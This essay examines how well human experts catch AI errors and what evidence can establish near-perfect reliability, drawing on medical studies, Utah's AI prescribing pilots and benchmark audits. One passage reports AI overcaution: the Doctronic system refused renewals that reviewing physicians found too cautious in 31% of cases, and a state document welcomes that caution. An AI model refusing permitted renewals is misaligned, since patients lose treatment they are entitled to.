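None of these studies measured how often experts catch an AI system's errors when it is wrong in only one in 1,000 cases. The rarest targets were the cancers in the mammography study, at about 1%, and those radiologists were looking for disease rather than checking an AI's answers.

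Such a study would be hard to run. To see how a reviewer responds to 50 errors at that rate, researchers would need 50,000 cases, which would take more than 800 hours to read at one minute each. At its early pace, Doctronic's system would need decades to complete that many prescription renewals.

It is also unsafe to generalize from the existing results. When one case in ten contained a target, Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% of targets and the students classifying blood cells missed 51%. The task can evidently matter as much as rarity. A prescription for ten times the usual dose might stand out no matter how rare such errors are, but a missing question about kidney disease might not.

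One argument for keeping the expert is that the breast radiologists, whose daily work is finding rare cancers, still found 70% of the planted ones. But a system with a 0.1% error rate makes errors ten times rarer than those cancers, and it gives the reviewer a plausible answer each time, which is an argument for withdrawing the expert. The evidence suggests that the detection rate would be lower in those conditions, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate.

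### Skills that go unused

An attentive reviewer may still miss errors if she no longer does the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work deprives people of the experience they need when the automation fails. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

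The best-known medical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. Four clinics had introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths in the bowel, but doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In the colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool arrived and 22.4% afterwards.

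Critics noted that the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies after adopting the tool, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Each period lasted only about three months, which seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have become less attentive when the tool was off, which would be easier to reverse.

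The long-term risk may be greater for people who never acquire the skill. A pathologist with 20 years' experience learned from thousands of ordinary slides. If AI takes over ordinary slides, her successors will have to learn another way, or they will be like the less experienced pathologists who followed the AI's low-confidence mistakes.

### Planted errors

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect, including making people slow down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was giving people bursts of cases in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers. This also raised false alarms. Kunar is more optimistic about pairs and cites experiments in which two readers missed fewer cancers than one.

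*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* found that showing people where they had looked didn't help either. Higher rewards for finding rare targets did improve detection, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

An employer could use the successful method in daily work by planting errors among the real cases. Epping and colleagues tested something similar with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where members of the public compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Participants classified images of white blood cells and received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. Half of these known images showed cancerous cells for some participants, and 20% did for others. Among the remaining, unlabeled images, 20% showed a cancerous cell.

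Participants who saw more cancerous cells among the labeled images missed fewer in the unlabeled ones but raised more false alarms. This trade-off could be worthwhile in cancer screening, but it is riskier when a person reviews a very accurate system, because even a small rise in false corrections could cancel the gain.

Planting errors would also add work. If a system gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, a manager would have to add about 110 planted errors to every 1,000 real answers for 10% of the answers to contain an error. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because a doctor who gets used to spotting wrong doses may be no better at noticing that the system didn't ask about pregnancy. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a patient.

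Even a few planted errors could help measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Evans and colleagues suggest routinely using them to audit radiologists, since a clinic otherwise has trouble finding out what its staff have missed. A company that reviews AI output could do the same instead of assuming a detection rate for its reviewers.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't raise the number of targets people see. They asked some participants for the probability that a cell was cancerous, then averaged the answers and used the known images to correct the group's tendency to guess too low. With the corrections, the group missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% under simple yes-or-no voting, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones. The method requires several reviewers for each case, which would be expensive if they were doctors.

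### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer can't defer to it in that first judgment. In one of Kunar's experiments, students first judged each mammogram without help, then saw the software's marks and gave a final answer. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and did not raise more false alarms.

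However, when the software marked a cancer correctly, students who had made up their minds before seeing the marks missed it 11% of the time, compared with 6% for students who saw the marks immediately. The first group may have been reluctant to change their answers. Kunar also let students choose whether to see the marks, but they looked at them on only 34% of the images and missed more cancers overall.

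Judging first might also reduce the prevalence effect for a doctor reviewing prescriptions. She would be deciding which patients should have their drug renewed instead of searching for the system's rare mistakes, and software could then show her where she and the system disagreed. Refusals aren't rare, since in Utah the system itself declined to recommend renewal in more than a quarter of cases. But she would have to do all the work the system was meant to save her.

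### Flagged cases

An easier approach is to tell the reviewer which answers deserve more attention. A general warning may be too weak. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the software's drawbacks made no difference, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced their reliance on the software.

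*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of warnings about particular cases. Seventy-two physicians with AI training, split into two groups, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a colored traffic light for each suggestion. Each rating was the average from three AI models from different developers or model families.

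The physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since they received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which of the two helped. It also doesn't show how physicians would respond after months of green lights.

Flags can also make errors less rare for the reviewer. In an invented example, a system gives 10,000 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 200, including eight of the wrong ones. A doctor who reviews only the flagged answers will meet an error in one case out of 25 instead of one in 1,000. She should catch a larger share of the errors she sees, and she will have more time for each answer. But nobody will check the other 9,800 answers, which contain two errors.

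In the pathology study, the AI's six missed cancers all had low confidence scores, so flagging low-confidence slides would have caught them. But the AI also mistook three precancerous growths for cancer, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three. If they had seen only the low-confidence slides, two of those patients would have kept a false diagnosis of cancer.

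## Whether expert review improves on the system alone

The French pathologists corrected some of the AI's mistakes and accepted others. Their review helps patients if it removes more errors than it adds. To measure this, researchers have to test the AI alone, the expert alone, and the two together. The AI alone found 33 of the 39 invasive cancers (about 85%), more than the pathologists found without it but fewer than they found with it. In many other studies, the expert and AI together have not outperformed the better of the two alone.

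### Experiments up to 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

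The combination of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate.

Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. In the other, people identified birds in pictures. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, though they didn't test this.

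Many participants in these experiments were students or online workers, but doctors can have the same trouble. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4. Raters scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing who had used it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

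Goh and colleagues thought the physicians might have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined part of the prompting explanation, using chat logs from two trials. Physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short questions, so the problem may be how they used the answers.

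GPT-4 also had an advantage it wouldn't have with a real patient. Somebody had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is part of a doctor's work.

### More recent comparisons

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, had the clinician and the AI each assess the case before the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. This helped the clinicians more than GPT-4 had helped Goh's physicians. Their average score was still below the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

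*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt lawsuits in which the person sued doesn't respond. A court can rule against that person by default, but it should first check that the creditor has met certain legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students real cases from Los Angeles and up to ten minutes for each. Half the students had an AI assistant that judged whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on.

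Worledge and colleagues also tested the assistant alone. Students using it were one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements and less accurate on the seventh. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the students improved on the system.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest result in favor of experts. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. They read the X-rays without AI and then, at least eight weeks later, with it.

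The table shows the accuracy or score that each study reported. The rows measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Person with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Written medical cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Written medical cases, AI summary | 75% | 90% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first |
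| Date of last payment in debt cases | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Fractures in children with fragile bones | 83% | 75% | 91% |

The fracture tool did badly partly because its makers hadn't trained it specifically on children with this disease. An earlier study had found it 90% accurate in adults. An average accuracy figure can hide poor results in small groups such as these children, and here expert review reduced the errors. Radiologists using the tool averaged 4.7 false alarms and 5.3 misses over 107 examinations, compared with 18 and 9 for the tool alone.

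In 86 instances, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI about a fracture, and they were right in 76 of them. The radiologists made those judgments before they saw the AI's output, so the figure shows that they could see things the AI got wrong, but not that they would have overruled it.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, a study of sleep recordings, had more mixed results. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional scorers to mark arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. Doctors mostly rely on the number of arousals per hour. Scorers who worked by hand first and then used the AI for quality control often came closer to the reference count than the AI did. Those who had the AI's suggestions from the start generally did worse than the AI alone.

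The advantage didn't extend to individual arousals. Kraft and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a scorer misses events or marks false ones. The AI scored 0.70 against the annotations it was trained on, while the scorers using it for quality control scored 0.56. When the reference was a consensus of human scorers, the scorers using the AI got 0.57 and the AI alone got 0.51, but this gap could be due to chance, and the consensus included the participants' earlier work.

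The total number of arousals can be right even if many individual judgments are wrong, because ten missed arousals and ten false ones cancel out. The scorers tended to count too few arousals, while the AI counted too many because its developers had set it to avoid misses. Adjusting the software might therefore provide some of the benefit of human review more cheaply. A stricter setting would have raised the AI's F1 score against the consensus from 0.51 to 0.59, slightly above the teams' score.

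### What the expert can add

An expert can correct a system only when the system is wrong and the expert is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that this was true of only 8.9% of items. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, so people who always knew when to overrule it could have raised accuracy to about 78%. When the researchers gave people the items on which the AI was less confident, accuracy rose to only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

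If a system errs once in 1,000 answers, even a perfect reviewer can raise its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a theoretical paper, how much of the possible gain a team achieves depends on how much the person's mistakes overlap with the system's and how well people can judge when they are likely to be right.

Experts are most likely to be right where the system is wrong if they have information it lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI's predictions didn't use the history, which included laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason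 for ordering the X-ray. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest specialists.

The patients' histories made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions didn't, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. So a radiologist may have something to add to an AI's reading, but she may not know how to combine that reading with her own.

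Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI then reports a high probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she treats this as a second piece of evidence, she will become too confident. In the researchers' model, giving the predictions too little weight only reduces their benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make them harmful.

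These radiologists trusted the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Radiologists can make either mistake, and experience may change which is more common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a hospital system where AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, which suggests that any effect on deaths was small.

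A team can also become more accurate overall while getting worse at catching the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. Adopting the AI's correct answers makes a person more accurate, but it adds nothing to what the client could get from the AI alone.

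The law students partly avoided this problem. Working alone, they were less accurate than the assistant on all seven requirements, but with its help they caught most of its mistakes. The quotations probably helped, because checking a quoted payment date is much easier than finding the date in 55 pages of documents.

The requirement for a sworn declaration comes closest to testing a very accurate system. The assistant alone was right 98% of the time, and students using it were right 99% of the time. But every case they reviewed had a valid declaration, so the assistant's only errors were false warnings. The result does not show whether the students would have noticed a missing declaration that the assistant had overlooked.

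### When a few errors matter most

All these comparisons count errors without regard to the harm they do. To include severity in the earlier formula, give each minor error a weight w₁ and each grave error a weight w₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of the system's answers that contain minor and grave errors, and d₁ and d₂ the shares of those errors that the reviewer corrects. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of right answers that she turns into minor and grave errors. Review then reduces harm only if

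w₁e₁d₁ + w₂e₂d₂ > (1 − e₁ − e₂)(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂).

Suppose a system handles 10,000 prescription renewals and gets ten wrong. Nine of the errors are minor, such as renewing a hay fever tablet that the patient no longer needs. The other is grave, because the system renews a blood thinner for a woman who has developed a bleeding ulcer. A doctor who reviews all 10,000 renewals stops the blood thinner and corrects four of the minor errors. She also wrongly refuses 20 renewals, and those patients get their tablets a few days late. Count each minor error or delay as one unit of harm and the grave error as 100. (These figures are invented.)

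| | Minor errors | Grave errors | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 9 | 1 | 10 | 109 |
| With review | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Review more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by over three-quarters. It would still be worthwhile if the grave error were only 17 times as harmful as a minor one. If the grave error counts as 100 units of harm, review reduces expected harm as long as the doctor has more than a 16% chance of noticing it. The breast radiologists caught cancers at a far higher rate than that, though those cancers were much more common than one in 10,000.

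However, suddenly stopping a blood thinner can lead to a stroke. If one of the 20 wrong refusals causes a stroke, and it also counts as 100 units, the total harm with review is 124, which is worse than the system alone. A drug that is dangerous to renew by mistake may also be dangerous to stop. The doctor can lower this risk by phoning the patient before refusing, or by approving a few days' supply while she checks.

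The choice of weights also affects what counts as a sensible correction. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist weighs the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss. If a miss is nine times as harmful, she should report the disease whenever she thinks its probability is above 10%. Most of those reports could be false alarms even though she is doing her job well. But developers can build the same weights into an AI system, so a preference for caution doesn't by itself require a human reviewer.

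The hospital data on blood clots show how hard it is to apply such weights. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't reported. In 54% of those later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot. A false diagnosis can expose a patient to blood thinners she doesn't need, while a missed clot can kill her, so overruling the AI could be worthwhile even if it is often a mistake. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' figures don't show whether it was worthwhile in these cases.

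Worledge and colleagues did separate errors by severity. Their students made 11 reviews of cases with defects serious enough to bar a judgment. Students with the assistant correctly rejected 82% of these, and those without it rejected 73%, a difference of one case. Errors this serious are usually rare, so even a fairly large study may include too few to show whether reviewers catch them.

### Dividing the cases

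An expert could take some cases and leave the rest to the system, instead of checking every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combinations did slightly better than the better of people or AI alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate how best to divide chest X-rays between AI and radiologists. For each possible AI prediction, they compared the accuracy and cost of leaving the decision to the AI, to an unaided radiologist, or to a radiologist who could see the prediction. In the best arrangement, the AI or an unaided radiologist decided most cases, and radiologists who could see the prediction decided few.

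This follows from how the radiologists used the AI's predictions. Seeing them helped when the AI was very confident, but in those cases the AI could often decide alone. When the AI was unsure, seeing its prediction made the radiologists less accurate, so it was better to withhold it. If radiologists learned to combine the predictions properly with their own judgment, the best arrangement would assign many more cases to radiologists working with AI help. Rajpurkar, an advocate of separate roles, and his co-authors calculated these benefits rather than testing the arrangement in a hospital.

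*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that accuracy rose from 87.7% with an AI rater alone to 89.3% when human raters took the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the human raters also saw evidence that an AI had gathered, without its reasoning or verdict. This suggests a way to use AI help without encouraging people to defer to it. But dividing cases by confidence helped very little in Xu and colleagues' study, where the AI was often confident when wrong.

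With a near-perfect system, the expert also has to be very accurate on the cases she takes. The invented system described earlier gives 10,000 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 200, including eight of the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Cases the doctor handles | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides everything | 0 | 10 |
| The doctor reviews every answer, correcting 60% of errors and spoiling 0.1% of right answers | 10,000 | About 14 |
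| The doctor decides the flagged cases and gets 2% wrong | 200 | 6 |
| The doctor decides the flagged cases and gets 5% wrong | 200 | 12 |

The system is wrong in 4% of the flagged cases, so the doctor helps only if she is wrong less often than that. She may not be, since cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. If she is, giving her only the flagged cases removes more errors in this example than having her review every case, and it takes far less of her time.

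The main drawback of dividing cases by the system's confidence is that the system may be confident because it lacks an important fact. The clinical history helped Agarwal's radiologists, but radiologists can't use it to correct the system on cases they never see. A clinic could reduce this risk by also choosing cases for review based on facts about the patient. For instance, a doctor could handle every renewal for patients who recently left the hospital, however confident the system is.

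## Whether near-perfect reliability can be shown before the expert leaves

Many of the worked examples so far assume a system that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. Before a doctor stops checking such a system, someone has to show that its error rate is that low. The obvious way is for experts to check many of its answers, but when errors are rare, even a long run of correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems.

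### The rule of three

Suppose doctors check 250 prescription renewals and find nothing wrong. The system may still make errors, because a system that errs occasionally can get through 250 cases by luck. If its error rate is p and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that it gets n cases right in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

By convention, statisticians rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

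(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

| Cases checked, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
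| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So 250 clean renewals are consistent with an error rate 12 times the one assumed in the examples.

In practice a company would need more cases than this, because a good system can fail the test by bad luck. A system that errs once in 2,000 cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without an error. A single error raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 cases to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

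The standard a system must meet matters as much as the method used to test it. If the system only has to beat doctors who err 1% of the time, 300 cases without an error are enough. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such cases.

### What testing can't establish

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem when computers began to fly airliners. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running side by side.

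Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also considered a shortcut in which several teams would each write their own version of a program, and the aircraft would use the output that most versions agreed on. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one modestly and multiply the failure rates to get a very low combined rate. But they argued that engineers can't simply assume independence, and that confirming it by experiment would take as long as testing the whole system.

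In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an engineer starts with no idea of a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

The same reasoning applies to prescriptions. If every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, then after n correct answers the chance that the next m are all correct is

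(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If we start out knowing nothing about the failure rate, then after 250 clean renewals the chance that the next 250 are also clean is 251/501, or about 50%, and the chance that the next 1,000 are clean is about 20%. Few people would start out knowing so little, but anyone who wants to claim better odds needs other evidence, such as a proof about the program or the record of similar ones. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be strong enough to support the reliability figures that aviation required.

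These arguments are about extreme reliability, but an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is much easier to test. A radiology company that handles a million scans a year could have specialists recheck 30,000 of them, though it would be expensive. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals in roughly its first nine months, and at that pace even 3,000 would take almost four years. Testing is hardest for rare diseases, because there may not be enough patients.

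### New patients and new versions

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Suppose a system wrongly renews 0.05% of prescriptions for most patients, but 5% for patients who have just left the hospital. If those patients make up 1% of the test, the overall error rate is about 0.1%. If the company then signs a contract with a hospital and their share rises to 10%, the error rate rises to about 0.55%, although the software hasn't changed. (These figures are invented.)

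The people who volunteer for a pilot may also differ from those who would use the system later. In its May 2026 memorandum on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it could not yet say with confidence how safe AI renewals are, partly because it didn't know why the pilot's users had chosen to take part. They might be healthier than other patients, or they might be unable to get an appointment because they have no regular doctor.

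The bound also stops applying when the model changes, because the old results came from a different system. Doctronic's founders are already considering changes. During the first five months, reviewing physicians thought 31% of the system's refusals to recommend renewal were too cautious, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. But the state's data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

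If Doctronic loosened the system, it would approve cases that the tested version had refused, and that version's record would be little evidence of how accurate the new approvals were. Frequent updates cause a similar problem on a larger scale. A company that checks 1,000 cases a month and releases a new version every month will have only 1,000 checked cases per version, too few to show that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

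Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by running each new version on cases that doctors have already judged. This takes little effort and will show whether an update has broken something that used to work. The results are less convincing if the developers used the same cases to adjust the new version, because the system may do better on those cases than on new ones.

### Doctronic's three phases

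Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's original agreement with Doctronic, physicians in the pilot would review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Even if physicians found no errors among the first 1,250 patients, assuming one renewal each, the error rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or about 1 in 400.

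The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no minimum rate.

The state has since tightened the conditions for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions, where previously 250 across all groups were enough. The change improves the evidence for less common drugs. If blood thinners made up 2% of renewals, the old total would have included only about five, and five error-free cases are consistent with an error rate as high as 45%. With 250 error-free cases, the upper bound falls to 1.2%.

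But the new rule counts prescriptions filled, whether or not they were correct. The office must still approve each move to the second phase, so a lot depends on how it judges the results.

Doctronic's earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the source of its 99.2% figure, provides only limited support for near-perfect reliability. Four treatment plans were mismatched, so the 95% confidence interval for the mismatch rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.0%. The company also reported no "clinical hallucinations", or invented medical content, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

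None of those consultations tested renewals. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the study was still the only publication about Doctronic's technology in July 2026. The company's scientists wrote it, and it had not been independently reviewed. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic said it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later that year.

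The pilot's early results do concern renewals, but the second physician saw only the recommendations that the first had not approved, so the second opinion could only raise the approval rate, which went from 91% to 97%. If another physician had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, only about 86% of the recommendations would have had no objection from either physician. Which figure to use depends on whether one doctor's approval is enough.

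### Whether Doctronic has worked without a doctor

Press accounts give different impressions of whether Doctronic's system has ever renewed prescriptions without a physician's approval. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah was letting a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor". On the same day, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that doctors were reviewing every refill order during the initial phase and that the company expected to fully automate the process soon.

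The state's documents support the second account. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the pilot was in its first phase and that a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board the same thing in April 2026, and the May memorandum described the first phase as current. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

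An earlier move is also unlikely because fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250. A physician had therefore probably approved every renewal up to October 2026, when the agreement's one-year term was due to end. The state says any extension requires a new decision.

If this is right, Utah has no data yet on how Doctronic's system performs when nobody checks a renewal before the patient gets it. Many descriptions that call the program "autonomous" refer to what the agreement would eventually allow.

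### Nolla Health and the monthly sample

Nolla Health, a New York company, runs Utah's acne pilot, which began on October 5, 2026. Its app scores the acne in photographs of the patient's face and chooses a treatment from a short list of creams and gels. Unlike Doctronic's system, the app can start a new treatment.

The pilot has three stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in the first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. HealthDay (2026) mentions only one physician and reports that this stage covers 100 patients. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them every week. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

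To advance, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a reason, such as pregnancy, to refuse treatment or call a physician.

A threshold of 95% is a reasonable way to screen out a poor system, but it allows 50 disagreements in every 1,000 prescriptions. An app that agrees with physicians only 90% of the time in the long run also has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on a sample of 100 by chance.

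The rule on hard stops is stricter, though its value depends on how many patients trigger one. If ten of the first 100 do and the app catches them all, it could still be missing as many as 26% of such patients in the long run. (With so few cases, 3/n is too rough, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

The monthly sample is even less suited to finding rare errors. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 is wrong, and a physician reviews 100. The chance that her sample includes at least one wrong prescription is

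1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

In nine months out of ten, the sample will contain no errors, just as it would if the app never erred. The physician would need to sample for about 30 months to have a 95% chance of including an error, and by then the app would have issued about 30 wrong prescriptions. She might also overlook an error in her sample. If she notices 60% of the errors there, she will catch about one in every 17 that the app makes.

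Random samples are much better at detecting common errors than rare ones. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 100 would include at least one error 99.4% of the time. A monthly sample is therefore useful for detecting sudden failures, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000 within any reasonable time.

### When experts disagree with one another

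The calculations so far have treated the physician's verdict as correct, but physicians often disagree with each other. When they do so more often than the system errs, their rate of agreement with the system can't show its error rate.

Suppose a reviewer objects to 5% of a system's right answers and accepts half of its wrong ones. The table shows how often she would agree with each of two systems, and how often a slightly more lenient reviewer would agree with the worse one.

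| System's error rate | Right answers the reviewer objects to | Agreement with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 94.96% |
| 1% | 5% | 94.55% |
| 1% | 4.6% | 94.95% |

With the same reviewer, a tenfold increase in the error rate lowers agreement by only 0.4 percentage points. Researchers would need more than 20,000 cases to detect that difference reliably. If they didn't know how often the reviewer objects to right answers, even a larger sample wouldn't show which row is true, because the first and last rows have nearly identical agreement rates.

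The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that physicians agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as with one another. This is good evidence that the system's recommendations resemble a typical physician's, which matters to people who only want it to match a doctor. But a perfect system and one that made a serious error every few hundred cases might both have got the same result.

Counting every disagreement as an error can also understate the system's accuracy. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, experts reviewed the urgent-care cases in which its system's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's and judged that the system had performed better in 36.1% of them.

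Nolla's pilot should provide better data than Doctronic's if two physicians independently review every prescription. The state could then measure how often they disagree with each other on the same cases, including cases where the first approved the app's choice. It could also ask a panel to settle each disagreement with the help of a fresh examination. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews, which may reassure people who don't trust a company's own reviewers. (For Doctronic, the state has started an independent evaluation.)

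None of this would reveal errors that the physicians and the app all make. If everyone misjudges the same unusual rash, the case will count as a success.

### Faulty answer keys

Even in programming and mathematics, where experts can write down the correct answers in advance, they make mistakes in the answer keys used to test AI systems. Two audits in 2026 found many of these mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that software developers screened before release. An AI system writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests decide whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that AI models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

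That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, on which a perfect programmer could have been marked wrong. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could inflate their scores. In September the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

Epoch AI had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. A June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to the institute's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrected version of the hardest tier has only 43 problems. Even if every answer in the key were now right and a system solved all 43, its error rate on similar problems could still be almost 7%.

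Errors in a test's answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose 1% of the answers in the key are wrong. If a system errs 5% of the time, about one in six of its apparent errors is actually an error in the key. If it errs 0.1% of the time, about ten in 11 are.

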